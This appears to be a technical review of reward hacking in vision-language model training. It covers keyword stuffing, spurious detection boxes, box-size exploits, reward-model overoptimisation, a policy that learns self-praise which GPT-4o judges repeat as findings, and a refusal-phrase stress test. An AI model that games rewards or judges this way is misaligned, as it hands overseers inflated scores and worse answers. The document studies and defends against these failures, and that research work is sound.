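With the answer-aware reward, an empty reply now scores lower than a useful answer, but a bare list of likely words scores higher than both. Coverage doesn't depend on word order, and a wrong word incurs only the usual 0.01 penalty. Once a response has matched 24 of the 60 words, another match adds about 0.04, so adding a word raises the expected reward if it has at least a one-in-four chance of being in the reference. The reward also doesn't take the image into account. "There is a fire" and "there is no fire" score almost the same, and invented visual details lower the score very little.

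The improvement over the outcome-only reward must come mostly from the keyword term, because the new reward halves the weight of the decision but keeps the full length penalty. Without the keyword term, and with the same lengths of 10 and 100 words, refusing would score higher than answering at any risk above 0.10, which is a worse threshold than the outcome-only reward's 0.23. On ambiguous items, answering gains 0.35 more than refusing from the decision score but loses 0.90 more to the length penalty, so it scores higher overall only if matching the reference adds more than the 0.55 difference.

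This reward cut the 2-billion-parameter model's hacking rate on clean data from 42.6% to 25.5% and raised its ROG from −0.98 to +0.21. The judge still scored 40% of the responses below the baseline's. Yao and colleagues saw a similar contrast on charts, where accuracy rose by 0.172 per unit of extra reward with a format-only reward and by 0.724 to 0.769 with answer-aware rewards.

### A reward for listing objects

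Rewards for locating objects can reinforce the wrong behavior, even though they look safer than keyword rules because they compare numbers with numbers. In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to draw a labeled box around every object in an image that matched any description in a list. Each list also included one to three descriptions taken from other images, most of which would match nothing.

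The researchers first used mean average precision (mAP) as the reward. This standard detection score is calculated for each category and then averaged. It rises when the model finds more of the real objects and falls when it adds false boxes. However, the standard program for computing mAP skips any category that has no real object in the data. Training scores one image at a time, so the program skips every description that matches nothing in that image, and false boxes for those descriptions do not lower the reward.

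If a photograph shows only two dogs and the prompt asks for dogs, cats and umbrellas, a model that draws two correct dog boxes gets the full score of 1. It still gets 1 if it adds two boxes for cats and two for umbrellas. The model therefore maximizes its reward by drawing a box whenever it is unsure whether an object is present.

Shen and colleagues observed this behaviour. Responses became much longer during training, especially without a KL penalty, as the model listed more and more objects and repeated some boxes. The researchers then multiplied the reward by a factor that penalises extra boxes:

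reward = min(1, number of real objects ÷ number of predicted boxes) × mAP

The six boxes in the photograph of the dogs now earn 2/6, or 0.33. The table compares the results on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and on OVDEval, a harder detection benchmark.

| Training reward | COCO mAP | COCO precision | COCO recall | OVDEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.2 | 56.1 | 33.8 | 25.5 |
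| mAP | 11.8 | 46.0 | 33.3 | 21.7 |
| mAP with the count factor | 21.1 | 67.3 | 43.8 | 31.0 |

Training on plain mAP left the model worse than before training, even when the test also used mAP. The test pools all images, and every COCO category occurs in some of them, so false boxes lower the test score. A reward and a test with the same name can therefore favour different behaviour. The model trained with the count factor also beat one trained by supervised fine-tuning, which scored 18.5 on COCO and 26.5 on OVDEval. The differences are large, but the paper does not report repeated runs with different random seeds.

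The count factor still doesn't penalize some wrong guesses. If an image contains four dogs and the model has found two, it can add two boxes for absent cats without reducing its reward, because the number of boxes does not exceed the number of real objects. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2025) avoids this by using a reward based on F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted boxes that are right) with recall (the share of real objects found). If the two dog boxes are exact, F1 is 0.67, and adding the two false boxes lowers it to 0.5.

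### Rewards for the size and position of a box

Models that operate computers need to find a button or icon in a screenshot when given its description. *GUI-G1* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared two common rewards for this task. The hit reward is 1 if the centre of the predicted box lies inside the correct box, and 0 otherwise. The overlap reward is the intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so an exact match scores 1.

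In training runs on 900 examples with a 3-billion-parameter model, each reward improved its own measure and harmed the other. With the hit reward, more predicted boxes had their centres on the target, but the boxes shrank and IoU fell later in training. With the overlap reward, IoU rose and the boxes grew, but fewer had their centres on the target.

An exact box earns the most under an overlap reward, but when the policy is slightly off, it loses less by drawing the box too large than too small. For a button of 100 by 40 pixels, a predicted box that extends 10 pixels too far on every side has an IoU of 0.56, whereas one that is 10 pixels too small on every side has an IoU of 0.40. The hit reward does not favour large boxes, since a dot in the centre of the button earns as much as an exact box. Zhou and colleagues attribute the shrinking to GRPO selecting small boxes that lie in the core of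 the target.

The shrinking does no harm if the system only clicks on the centre of the box, but it matters if a later step uses the box itself, for example to crop the screenshot. *GUI-C²* (2026) avoids this problem by having the model output a click and a box separately and rewarding each by its own criterion.

Zhou and colleagues combined the two rewards and added a third term to control the size:

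reward = hit + 0.25 × IoU + 0.125 × box term

For the box term, the program measures how far each edge of the predicted box is from the correct edge, as a fraction of the screen's width or height. It subtracts each fraction from 1 and takes the harmonic mean of the four results, so an exact box scores 1.

According to the paper, adding this term improved both accuracy and IoU and brought box sizes closer to the correct ones. However, the term penalises a box of the wrong size surprisingly little. On a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, a dot in the centre of the example button scores 0.98 on the box term. After weighting, the dot loses only 0.003 points on that term, compared with 0.25 on the IoU term. The box term may therefore help mainly when every box in a group misses the target. Hit and IoU are then zero for all of them, so GRPO can identify the closest miss only from the box term.

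The box term did not work by itself, because the model stopped producing correctly formatted output. The researchers think this happened because poor predictions also earned rewards. A box right beside the example button scores 0.97 without touching it, which is consistent with that explanation.

The final model reached 90.3% on ScreenSpot, a benchmark for finding screen elements, compared with 87.5% for an earlier model of similar size trained with hit and overlap rewards. The researchers had also removed the reasoning before the answer and changed the GRPO formula, and the two models used different training data, so the 2.8-point difference does not measure the box term's effect.

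### Partial credit and copied positions

Many location rewards give partial credit for near misses, and small differences in the formula can change how much. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a mismatch between the paper and the released code for SE-GUI, an earlier method that rewards clicks for being close to the target. For a click at half the maximum distance, the paper's formula gives 0.25 and the code gives 0.75. The code also gives 0.5 for a readable coordinate, so this miss receives 1.25 of a possible 2.5 points. Developers should calculate rewards from the code that will run, not from the formula in a paper.

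A reward can also give partial credit for a crop that is too large. In *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026), the model can crop a screenshot to inspect a small target. It earns a bonus of 0.6 times the crop's IoU with the target, plus 0.4 if the crop contains the target's centre. A crop of nearly the whole screen therefore earns a little over 0.4, though it barely narrows the search. The paper acknowledges that broad crops can qualify and relies on a separate overlap reward to encourage tighter ones.

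A model can copy positions as well as words. *PointRL* (2026) trains a model to point at targets when the input also contains an auxiliary cue. It caps the reward for predictions that stay close to the cue but miss the target. Training with the full reward reached 65.58% accuracy, compared with 60.18% for a reward based only on distance to the target. Each figure comes from a single run, and the full reward includes other additions, so the cap may account for only part of the gain.

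### Flaws that training does not exploit

A flaw in how a reward is defined may turn out not to affect task results. Models that learn to click are commonly rewarded only if the click lands inside an annotated box, although a click outside the box sometimes does the right thing and a click inside it sometimes does the wrong one. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) compares training with this reward to training with one based on what the click actually did, using three random seeds. Averaged over the seeds, the outcome-based reward changed accuracy by −0.18, +0.06, −0.08 and +0.23 percentage points on four test sets. Differences for individual seeds were as large as 1.42 points but reversed with other seeds, so a single run could have made either reward look better.

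The study describes the errors in the box reward as label noise that averages out. The free boxes in *VLM-R1* did not average out, because the same simple habit earned extra reward on many images. A developer who finds an error in a reward should therefore ask whether one strategy could exploit it across many items. If none can, a more elaborate reward may not be worth the effort. *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models for operating phones and computers, likewise found that rewards with finer gradations performed about as well as a plain check of whether the click was inside the box, so the developers kept the plain check.

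Extra reward terms can also destabilize training. *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026) reports early experiments with a six-part reward that had 15 adjustable parameters and whose parts partly cancelled each other. Switching to a reward of IoU plus a small format term fixed the instability.

Training with a reward that has no obvious shortcut may also improve a model less than another method would. In *GuirlVG* (2025), reinforcement learning with a standard reward raised accuracy on ScreenSpot from 72.6% to 79.2%, but supervised fine-tuning for the same number of steps reached 82.6%.

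### Strategies to price before training

These five strategies cover most of the shortcuts above, and a developer can test them with the reward code and the training file:

- Refuse every request. Score refusals separately on harmless, risky and ambiguous items, then on the actual mix.
- Give the shortest answer that the program accepts, such as one word or a box the size of a dot.
- Give the longest answer that fits. Name every category in the prompt, or draw a box around the whole image.
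- Copy keywords. Use words from the question and the most common words in the reference answers, in any order. For location tasks, copy the position of any cue in the input.
- Answer without the image. Run the SFT baseline with a blank picture and score its responses. On the AI2D diagram questions, an answer match would pay this strategy about two-thirds of the maximum.

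## Using a reward model or an AI judge as the reward

Many tasks, such as describing a photograph well or declining a request tactfully, have no rule that a short program could check, so developers have another model score the responses. A developer can read a hand-written reward to work out which responses will score highly, but a model's scores depend on billions of weights, so the developer can find this out only by testing the model.

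### Fitting a reward model to preferences

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. The developer replaces the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. Most reward models score the whole response, although process reward models score each reasoning step. For each labelled pair of responses to the same image and prompt, the loss is:

loss = −log σ(score of the preferred response − score of the other response)

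The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z) turns the difference in scores into a probability that the label is right. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, this probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal and 2.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points lower. Training lowers the average loss by raising the scores of preferred responses relative to those of the responses they were compared with.

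The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 points to all of them changes nothing. A score of 3 on one photograph can therefore mean something different from a score of 3 on another. This is harmless in GRPO, which compares only responses to the same prompt. It is a more serious problem that the loss does not depend on why the scores differ. If people prefer accurate responses and these also tend to be longer, a reward model can lower its loss by measuring length, which is much easier than checking a stated colour against the image.

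The loss also corrects scores only on the responses in the dataset, which particular models generated before reinforcement learning began. As training changes the policy, its responses become less like those in the dataset. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that accuracy on a benchmark of ready-made pairs may therefore be misleading, because during training the reward model scores only the policy's own responses.

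Reinforcement learning favors responses that the reward model or judge scores too high. Suppose each score equals the response's true quality plus a random error. The errors average out over all responses, but the highest-scoring responses tend to have positive errors, and training makes those responses more likely. If a feature of the text, such as a confident tone, causes the error, the policy can repeat that feature on every prompt.

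Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, measured how much accuracy multimodal reward models lose on unfamiliar responses. They trained each 8-billion-parameter model on one of three preference datasets. Average accuracy was 91.4% on new pairs from the same dataset and 68.1% on pairs from the other two, compared with 50% for guessing in both cases. Switching datasets only approximates how a policy changes during training, but both require the reward model to score responses unlike those it was trained on.

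### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of training text-only models against a reward model for a long time. Having people grade every checkpoint would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human judges. It labelled the pairs to which the researchers fitted smaller reward models, and it later scored the policies that they trained on those smaller models. Its score, which stood for true quality, rose, peaked and fell, roughly following this formula:

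change in true score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The following values are for an invented case with α = 1 and β = 0.5.

| KL divergence | d | Change in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.98 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0 |

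The true score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), here 2.72. By a KL divergence of about 55, the policy has lost all its gains in true score, though its proxy reward may still be rising. A better reward model has a smaller β. With β = 0.4, the peak moves to a KL divergence of about 20 and rises to 1.79. Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty did not measurably raise the true score at a given divergence, so its effect resembled stopping earlier.

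A developer can't use the formula to decide in advance when to stop, because estimating α and β requires measurements of true quality. When both constants are positive, the formula also always has true quality rising at first, so it doesn't describe runs like the text-only legal model's, where accuracy was already falling at the earliest checkpoints. The formula assumes that the reward model at least ranks the starting policy's responses fairly well.

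Later researchers tried to delay the decline by combining several reward models or separating length from quality, as Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rubric Dropout*. These remedies require developers to train and run extra models. In their own experiments, Yang, Guo and colleagues found a similar rise and fall when the reward came from an AI judge with a written list of criteria.

### A reward model that missed hallucinations

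In the first multimodal case, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained LLaVA-RLHF with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model fitted to human preferences supplies the reward (*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*). They paid about $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons, in which annotators had to choose the response with fewer hallucinations (statements that the image does not support) and consider helpfulness only if neither response had any.

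Even so, the reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the policy's responses. Both models started from the same kind of supervised fine-tuned model, so they were likely to misread the same images. If both mistakenly detect a rider on a parked motorcycle, the policy can describe the rider and still get a good score.

Sun and colleagues responded by giving the reward model written facts about the image. These were five human-written captions for each everyday photograph, and explanations of the answer for a set of knowledge questions. The reward model received this text during both training and scoring, so it could catch some false claims by comparing the response with the text. When a question had a known correct option, a separate rule deducted reward for choosing a different one. The researchers also added a length penalty because reinforcement learning had made responses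 longer, and the longer responses contained more hallucinations.

The table shows results for a policy with 7 billion parameters. MMBench and POPE have answer keys. On the other two benchmarks, GPT-4 graded the responses without seeing the images. For MMHal-Bench, which tests for hallucinations, GPT-4 also received a human-written answer and a list of what the image contains.

| Training | MMBench | POPE | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
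|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT baseline | 52.1 | 82.7 | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| RLHF, 7-billion reward model | 50.8 | 82.7 | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| RLHF, 13-billion reward model | 48.9 | 82.7 | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| RLHF with added facts and penalties, 13-billion reward model | 51.4 | 81.5 | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Ordinary RLHF with the larger reward model raised the LLaVA-Bench score by 7.1 points, but lowered the MMBench score by 3.2 and did not change the MMHal-Bench score. Sun and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement on hallucinations to the policy earning reward with longer responses. Their changes raised the MMHal-Bench score from 1.8 to 2.1 and recovered most of the loss on MMBench, though the POPE score fell slightly.

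It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the captions, because the comparison introduces the written facts, the penalty for wrong options and the length penalty together. MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive responses can score well on it, so the length penalty alone might explain part of the gain. One of their examples of a better response also contains a doubtful detail. When asked where a photograph was taken, the trained model named a particular airport in Houston, while the reference answer was just an airport in that city.

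Captions also cover only what their writers chose to mention, and few datasets have them. More recent systems can instead use an AI judge to check visual claims against the image itself.

### Reward models that barely use the image

A reward model may miss a false visual claim because it misreads the image or because it has learned to score responses mostly from their text. To test for the second problem, Li and colleagues removed the images from the three preference datasets, first only in testing and then in both training and testing. The figures are the percentages of pairs in which the reward model scored the preferred response higher.

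| Preference dataset | Images throughout | No images in the test | No images in fitting or testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 82.5 | 85.4 |
| POVID | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.5 |
| RLHF-V | 87.0 | 84.3 | 85.5 |

Removing the images from the test lowered accuracy by only 2.8 points on average. Reward models that had never received an image lost 1.2 points. A reward model can therefore predict most of the labels in these datasets from the text alone, and the training loss does little to make it learn the harder visual comparison.

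POVID illustrates how the cues arise. The worse response in each pair is a correct answer with hallucinations inserted, which often add details that the question did not ask for. A reward model can then score perfectly by penalising unrequested details, whether or not they are true. Length is another cue, but its direction depends on the dataset. The preferred response is longer in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs but only 31.5% of POVID pairs, so a length preference learned from one dataset lowers accuracy on the other. In one transfer test, the reward model fitted to POVID scored 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the text-only models stayed highly accurate when Li and colleagues balanced the lengths in the test.

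A small drop in accuracy without images shows that the text is sufficient on that test set, but it doesn't show how a reward model will behave when the textual cues are wrong. Li and colleagues therefore used the text-only reward model to divide each unfamiliar dataset into pairs it judged correctly and pairs it judged incorrectly. The standard multimodal reward model was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only model misjudged, with gaps between 14.2 and 57.5 points. Some of this gap may arise because those pairs are harder in general, but a reward model that relied mainly on the image should not fail so consistently on the same pairs as a model without images.

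They also tested which responses such reward models select. An 8-billion-parameter model produced 64 responses to each question, and the reward model picked the one with the highest score. GPT-4o then graded the selected responses on three benchmarks, one of which measures hallucinations.

| Reward model fitted to | Accuracy on its own dataset | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
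| None (no selection) | – | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| POVID | 100.0 | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| RLHF-V | 87.0 | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |

Selection with the POVID reward model lowered the LLaVA-Bench score by 3.7 points, even though the reward model was perfectly accurate on its own dataset. Selection with the RLHF-V reward model lowered the MM-Vet score by 3.5 points. Reinforcement learning would give a policy more opportunity to exploit the cues these models reward than selection does. For example, a policy trained on the POVID reward model might learn to leave out details instead of checking them.

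To make the reward model depend more on the image, Li and colleagues fitted a text-only reward model alongside it and weighted each training pair by:

weight = text-only loss ÷ (text-only loss + multimodal loss)

If the text-only loss is 0.1 and the multimodal loss is 0.3, the pair gets a weight of only 0.25, because the text alone reveals the answer. If the losses are 1.2 and 0.4, the weight is 0.75. This weighting raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered it by 1.2 points on familiar ones. It also improved selection results on all three benchmarks for all three reward models. Li and colleagues did not report a reinforcement learning run with the improved reward models, so the effect on a trained policy remains to be tested.

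### Whether accuracy predicts trained results

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gave an early warning against this. The researchers trained small text-only models on rewards for relevance, factuality and completeness, and the best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy. However, the most accurate reward model for factuality was right only 77% of the time. The researchers also graded the policies with other reward models that were right about 70% to 78% of the time, so the result may partly reflect grading errors.

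*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for text-only reward models, found that a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark was a good guide to how well it selected the best of several responses. For reinforcement learning, high accuracy was necessary but not sufficient, because results also depended on the training set-up. The difference probably arises partly because selection only chooses among responses the original model would already produce, while reinforcement learning can move the policy toward responses that no benchmark covers. The paper recommends that developers reuse the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model in their own training set-up instead of taking the finished model.

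In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two text-only generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which write out a comparison of two responses before choosing one. The models' scores on three accuracy benchmarks differed by at most 0.6 points. When the researchers used each model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, reward rose steadily in both runs. Average results on a range of tasks kept improving with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with RRM-32B.

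The two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, differed more in their reasons than in their choices. A reward model can make the right choice for the wrong reason. For example, when a user is upset about a failed presentation, it may prefer the sympathetic reply only because that reply has bullet points. A policy can exploit that preference by adding bullet points to everything. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare the reason for each correct choice with a reference explanation. Depending on the benchmark, the reasons did not match for 37% to 62% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 20% to 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

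Across seven reward models, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the results of the trained policies. A stricter score, which counts a choice only if its reason also matches the reference explanation, had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. Much of this contrast comes from one model, RRM-32B. Without it, the published scores give a correlation of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score, so accuracy looks like a reasonable guide that failed badly in one case. The stricter score may partly measure similarity to Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote most of the reference explanations and had the lowest mismatch rates of all the models tested.

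In another comparison from the same study, Lai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to predict preference labels, which raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 82.7% to 89.2%. The policy trained on it averaged 57.6, slightly below the 58.1 with the untrained version. When they also rewarded matching reasons, the policy averaged 59.7.

These averages combine scores that moved in opposite directions. With the best reward model (14 billion parameters), the policy's average rose from 53.9 to 61.7. All of that gain came from three conversation benchmarks graded by AI judges. On the five benchmarks with answer keys, code tests or other rule-based checks, scores fell by 0.4 to 1.4 points. The training prompts were conversational, so one would expect conversation to improve. But without human grades, it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from better conversation and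 how much from a style that AI judges score highly.

*R-Align*'s evidence is text-only, but Li and colleagues' selection results suggest the same conclusion for multimodal models. A developer choosing a reward model should measure its accuracy on responses from the actual policy, include pairs where the image and the textual cues disagree, and then confirm the choice with a short training run.

### Self-praise that raised the score

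In *Generative RLHF-V*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025) applied a generative reward model to multimodal training and documented the effects of overtraining it. Given an image, a request and two responses, the reward model identifies the relevant principles, explains its comparison and scores each response. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 if the response that people preferred got the higher score and −1 otherwise.

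The reward model was then used to train a policy with GRPO. It compared every response with each of the others in its group, in both orders, which cancels out order effects. A response's reward was its average score over these comparisons. With five responses per prompt, this takes 20 comparisons.

With two epochs of training (complete passes through the data), the generative method improved results by an average of 18.1% across seven benchmarks and four models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, compared with 5.3% for ordinary RLHF. The contrast was clearest on MM-Vet, a general visual benchmark, where the generative method raised all four models' scores by 3.0 to 9.1 points, while GRPO with a reward model that only outputs a number lowered them by 1.5 to 3.5 points.

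Zhou, Ji and colleagues next trained both the reward model and the policy for five epochs. The policy began adding praise for its own answers. For example, after naming the landmark in a photograph, it stated that the answer was comprehensive and highly accurate. The praise earned high rewards, as well as very high scores on two versions of LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4o was the judge. GPT-4o tended to repeat the praise in its assessment as if it were a finding.

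The researchers then removed the self-praise by hand and had the responses graded again. The scores fell below those of the policy trained for the normal two epochs, so the extra training had made the answers worse even though the benchmark score had risen a lot.

They suggest that overtraining had weakened the reward model's ability to read text in images, so it relied more on what the response claimed. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why GPT-4o, which hadn't had that training, accepted the same claims. A simpler possibility is that both judges gave weight to statements about a response's quality, and longer training gave the policy time to learn to include them. The experiment overtrained both models together, so it can't show whether the reward model had to be overtrained for this to happen. Training a policy for five epochs with the normal reward model would help test this.

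GPT-4o was not used in the reward and came from a different company than the Qwen models in the experiment. It still confirmed a false gain because it had the same weakness the policy had learned to exploit.

A developer can test for this suspected shared weakness by adding the same praise to the SFT baseline's responses and having the judge grade them again. If the scores rise, the judge is unsuitable for measuring the trained policy until the developer fixes the problem. Removing the suspicious passages from the trained policy's responses and regrading them shows how much of its score depends on those passages. Neither test finds a weakness that nobody has thought of, so the developer still needs an answer key or human graders for part of the evaluation. The headline gain of 18.1% warrants the same checks, since AI judges grade several of the benchmarks behind it.

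Another known weakness of AI judges is that they give credit to some responses that have no real content. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) fine-tuned text-only policies to produce such responses occasionally before reinforcement learning. They found that a judge's general accuracy poorly predicted whether the policy would go on to exploit the judge's flaws.

### Scoring against a written rubric

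One way to make an AI judge less dependent on general impressions is to give it a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is:

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for naming a symptom that needs urgent care, 3 for asking about current medication and 2 for being well organised. A well-organised response with no useful advice gets 2 of the 10 points, a reward of 0.2. The rubrics for thousands of prompts may include the same criterion for organisation, so a model that learns to write well-organised responses keeps getting reward for it.

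Yang and colleagues trained text-only models on rubrics, using GPT-4o mini to grade the responses. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 medical prompts not used in training. Both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same test responses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs 20 times as much per token, so it is affordable for occasional tests but not for grading every training response.

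For a policy with 8 billion parameters, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell to about 28% by step 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In a second experiment, on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. The reward on the training rubrics did not reveal either decline. Over the last third of the 600 steps, it averaged 98% in the medical run and 95% in the science run.

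The judges' scores moving in opposite directions is better evidence than the size of the gap between them. One judge may simply be stricter, but a constant difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises. The stronger judge might still have become less accurate as the responses changed, so Yang and colleagues also examined the responses. Late in training, these were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in the science run every one reached the length limit. The training judge's errors also almost all favoured the policy. In at most 3.1% of cases, it rejected a criterion that the stronger judge accepted.

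The proposed remedy, rubric dropout, randomly removes some criteria at each training step. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so comparisons within the group stay fair. A habit that satisfies one criterion no longer earns reward at every step. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy, first at the best checkpoint and then averaged over steps 400 to 600.

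| Criteria removed | Medical, best | Medical, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In the science run with half the criteria removed, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. In the medical experiment, removing 60% of the criteria made the late average half a point lower than with ordinary training, possibly because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer. The study has one run per setting, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

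Many rubrics state one requirement in several ways, so removing one copy can leave others that reward the same habit. If a requirement appears three times and each copy has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria together, which further improved the late scores in both subjects and at all three model sizes.

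If a developer can occasionally use a stronger judge for grading, saving checkpoints matters more than dropout. The best checkpoint of the ordinary science run scored 67.5%, about 10 points more than the late average of the best dropout run in the table. A little of that advantage comes from luck in choosing the highest of 30 scores. Choosing a checkpoint this way works only if the stronger judge doesn't share the weakness that the policy is exploiting, as GPT-4o did in the self-praise experiment.

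## How algorithm, model size and ambiguous data change the gap

The same flawed reward can do a lot of damage in one training run and little in another. The algorithm affects how strongly a high score changes the policy, model size affects which shortcuts the model can find, and the training data determine how often a shortcut is rewarded. Yao and colleagues varied all three in experiments on Qwen3-VL models, but they report only one run per setting. Several text-only studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about algorithms and model size.

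### How RLOO and DAPO differ from GRPO

RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, compares each response with the rest of its group:

advantage = reward of the response − mean reward of the other responses

GRPO calculates a response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward, which includes that response's own reward, and dividing by the standard deviation. Leaving the response out of the mean has little effect, since in a group of eight it multiplies every difference from the group mean by 8/7. *What Broke & Why* tells developers to expect a slightly cleaner method, not a different kind. Omitting the division matters more when rewards cover a wide range, because a response that scores far above the rest of its group then gets a large advantage.

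DAPO calculates advantages as GRPO does but changes other parts of the procedure:

- It discards groups in which every response has the same reward.
- It raises one of the limits on how far an update can change the probability of a word. With the usual clip range of 0.2, training gives no further credit for raising a probability above 1.2 times its previous value or lowering it below 0.8 times. DAPO typically sets the upper limit at 1.28, so unlikely words can become common sooner.
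- It gives every word in the batch equal weight. GRPO gives every response equal weight, so each word in a short response counts for more.

### A reward for one phrase

To compare the algorithms, Yao and colleagues used an extreme reward that does not depend on the image, the request or its risk. A response scores +5 if it is exactly "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request". Any other response containing "sorry" or "cannot" scores +1, and everything else scores −1. Responses longer than 15 words also lose 0.5 for every 5 extra words, so a helpful answer of 100 words scores −9.5. The researchers trained on 500 prompts for two epochs and tested on 500 items.

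The judge labelled 48% to 53% of outputs from models trained with GRPO as hacking (the RHR), depending on model size, and 67% to 68% of outputs from models trained with RLOO. With DAPO, the rate fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 48.5% at 4 billion and 45.5% at 8 billion. Yao and colleagues conclude that GRPO is the safest choice when a developer doubts the reward, although about half of the GRPO models' outputs were still failures.

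With 500 items, the sampling error is about ±4.4 percentage points. The difference between GRPO and RLOO is much larger than that, as is DAPO's improvement from 2 to 4 billion parameters. DAPO's small lead over GRPO at 8 billion parameters is within the sampling error, so DAPO caught up with GRPO but did not clearly overtake it, although the paper describes a "ranking inversion".

The worse rate, the share of items on which the trained model scores below the SFT baseline, differs less clearly between the algorithms. It was 62% to 75% for GRPO and 62% to 85% for RLOO. For DAPO, the judge called fewer responses hacking at 8 billion parameters than at 2 billion, and RHR fell by almost 22 points, but the worse rate on harmless requests fell only from 78.2% to 73.9%.

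RLOO's steady 67% to 68% may be the highest rate this test can produce. A policy that gave the fixed phrase to every prompt would correctly refuse the risky requests, which the judge's instructions don't count as hacking, so its RHR would be roughly the share of harmless requests in the test set. Yao and colleagues do not give that share, but if it is about two-thirds, the RLOO models had collapsed completely at every size, and GRPO's rate was about three-quarters of the maximum.

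### Whether normalisation protects GRPO

Yao and colleagues attribute GRPO's lower rate to its division by the standard deviation, which they think dilutes extreme rewards. Suppose one of eight responses is the fixed phrase, at +5, and the other seven are short answers at −1. The mean is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 1.98, so GRPO gives the phrase an advantage of 5.25 ÷ 1.98, or 2.65. RLOO gives it 5 − (−1), or 6.0. The table repeats the calculation for other rewards.

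| Rewards in a group of eight | GRPO advantage of the best response | RLOO advantage of the best response |
|---|---|---|
| One at +5, seven at −9.5 | 2.65 | 14.5 |
| One at +5, seven at −1 | 2.65 | 6.0 |
| One at +1, seven at −1 | 2.65 | 2.0 |
| One at 1, seven at 0 | 2.65 | 1.0 |

When one response beats seven equal ones, its GRPO advantage is always 2.65, whatever the margin. GRPO therefore gives large margins less weight than RLOO does, and small margins more. In the third row, where one response contains "sorry" and the others are short answers, GRPO pushes harder than RLOO toward the first step of the shortcut. Dividing all the rewards by 10 would shrink only RLOO's advantages, so the ranking of the two algorithms may depend on the scale of this reward.

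*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports that the strengthening effect harmed training. GRPO turned a very small auxiliary reward into full-sized advantages, and the language-model agents collapsed during training. Weakening an extreme reward also has a drawback, because one extreme score raises the group's standard deviation and so shrinks the differences between all the other responses. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) calculated offline that an error of four standard deviations left only 14.5% of the original contrast between the correctly scored responses.

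The stress test cannot show that the division caused the difference, because the RLOO runs also applied the KL penalty differently. In those runs, the penalty was subtracted from the reward before advantages were calculated, whereas GRPO applies it separately, after rescaling the rewards. Because the rewards were many points apart and the penalty's coefficient was 0.04, the penalty probably restrained the RLOO policy less than the GRPO policy.

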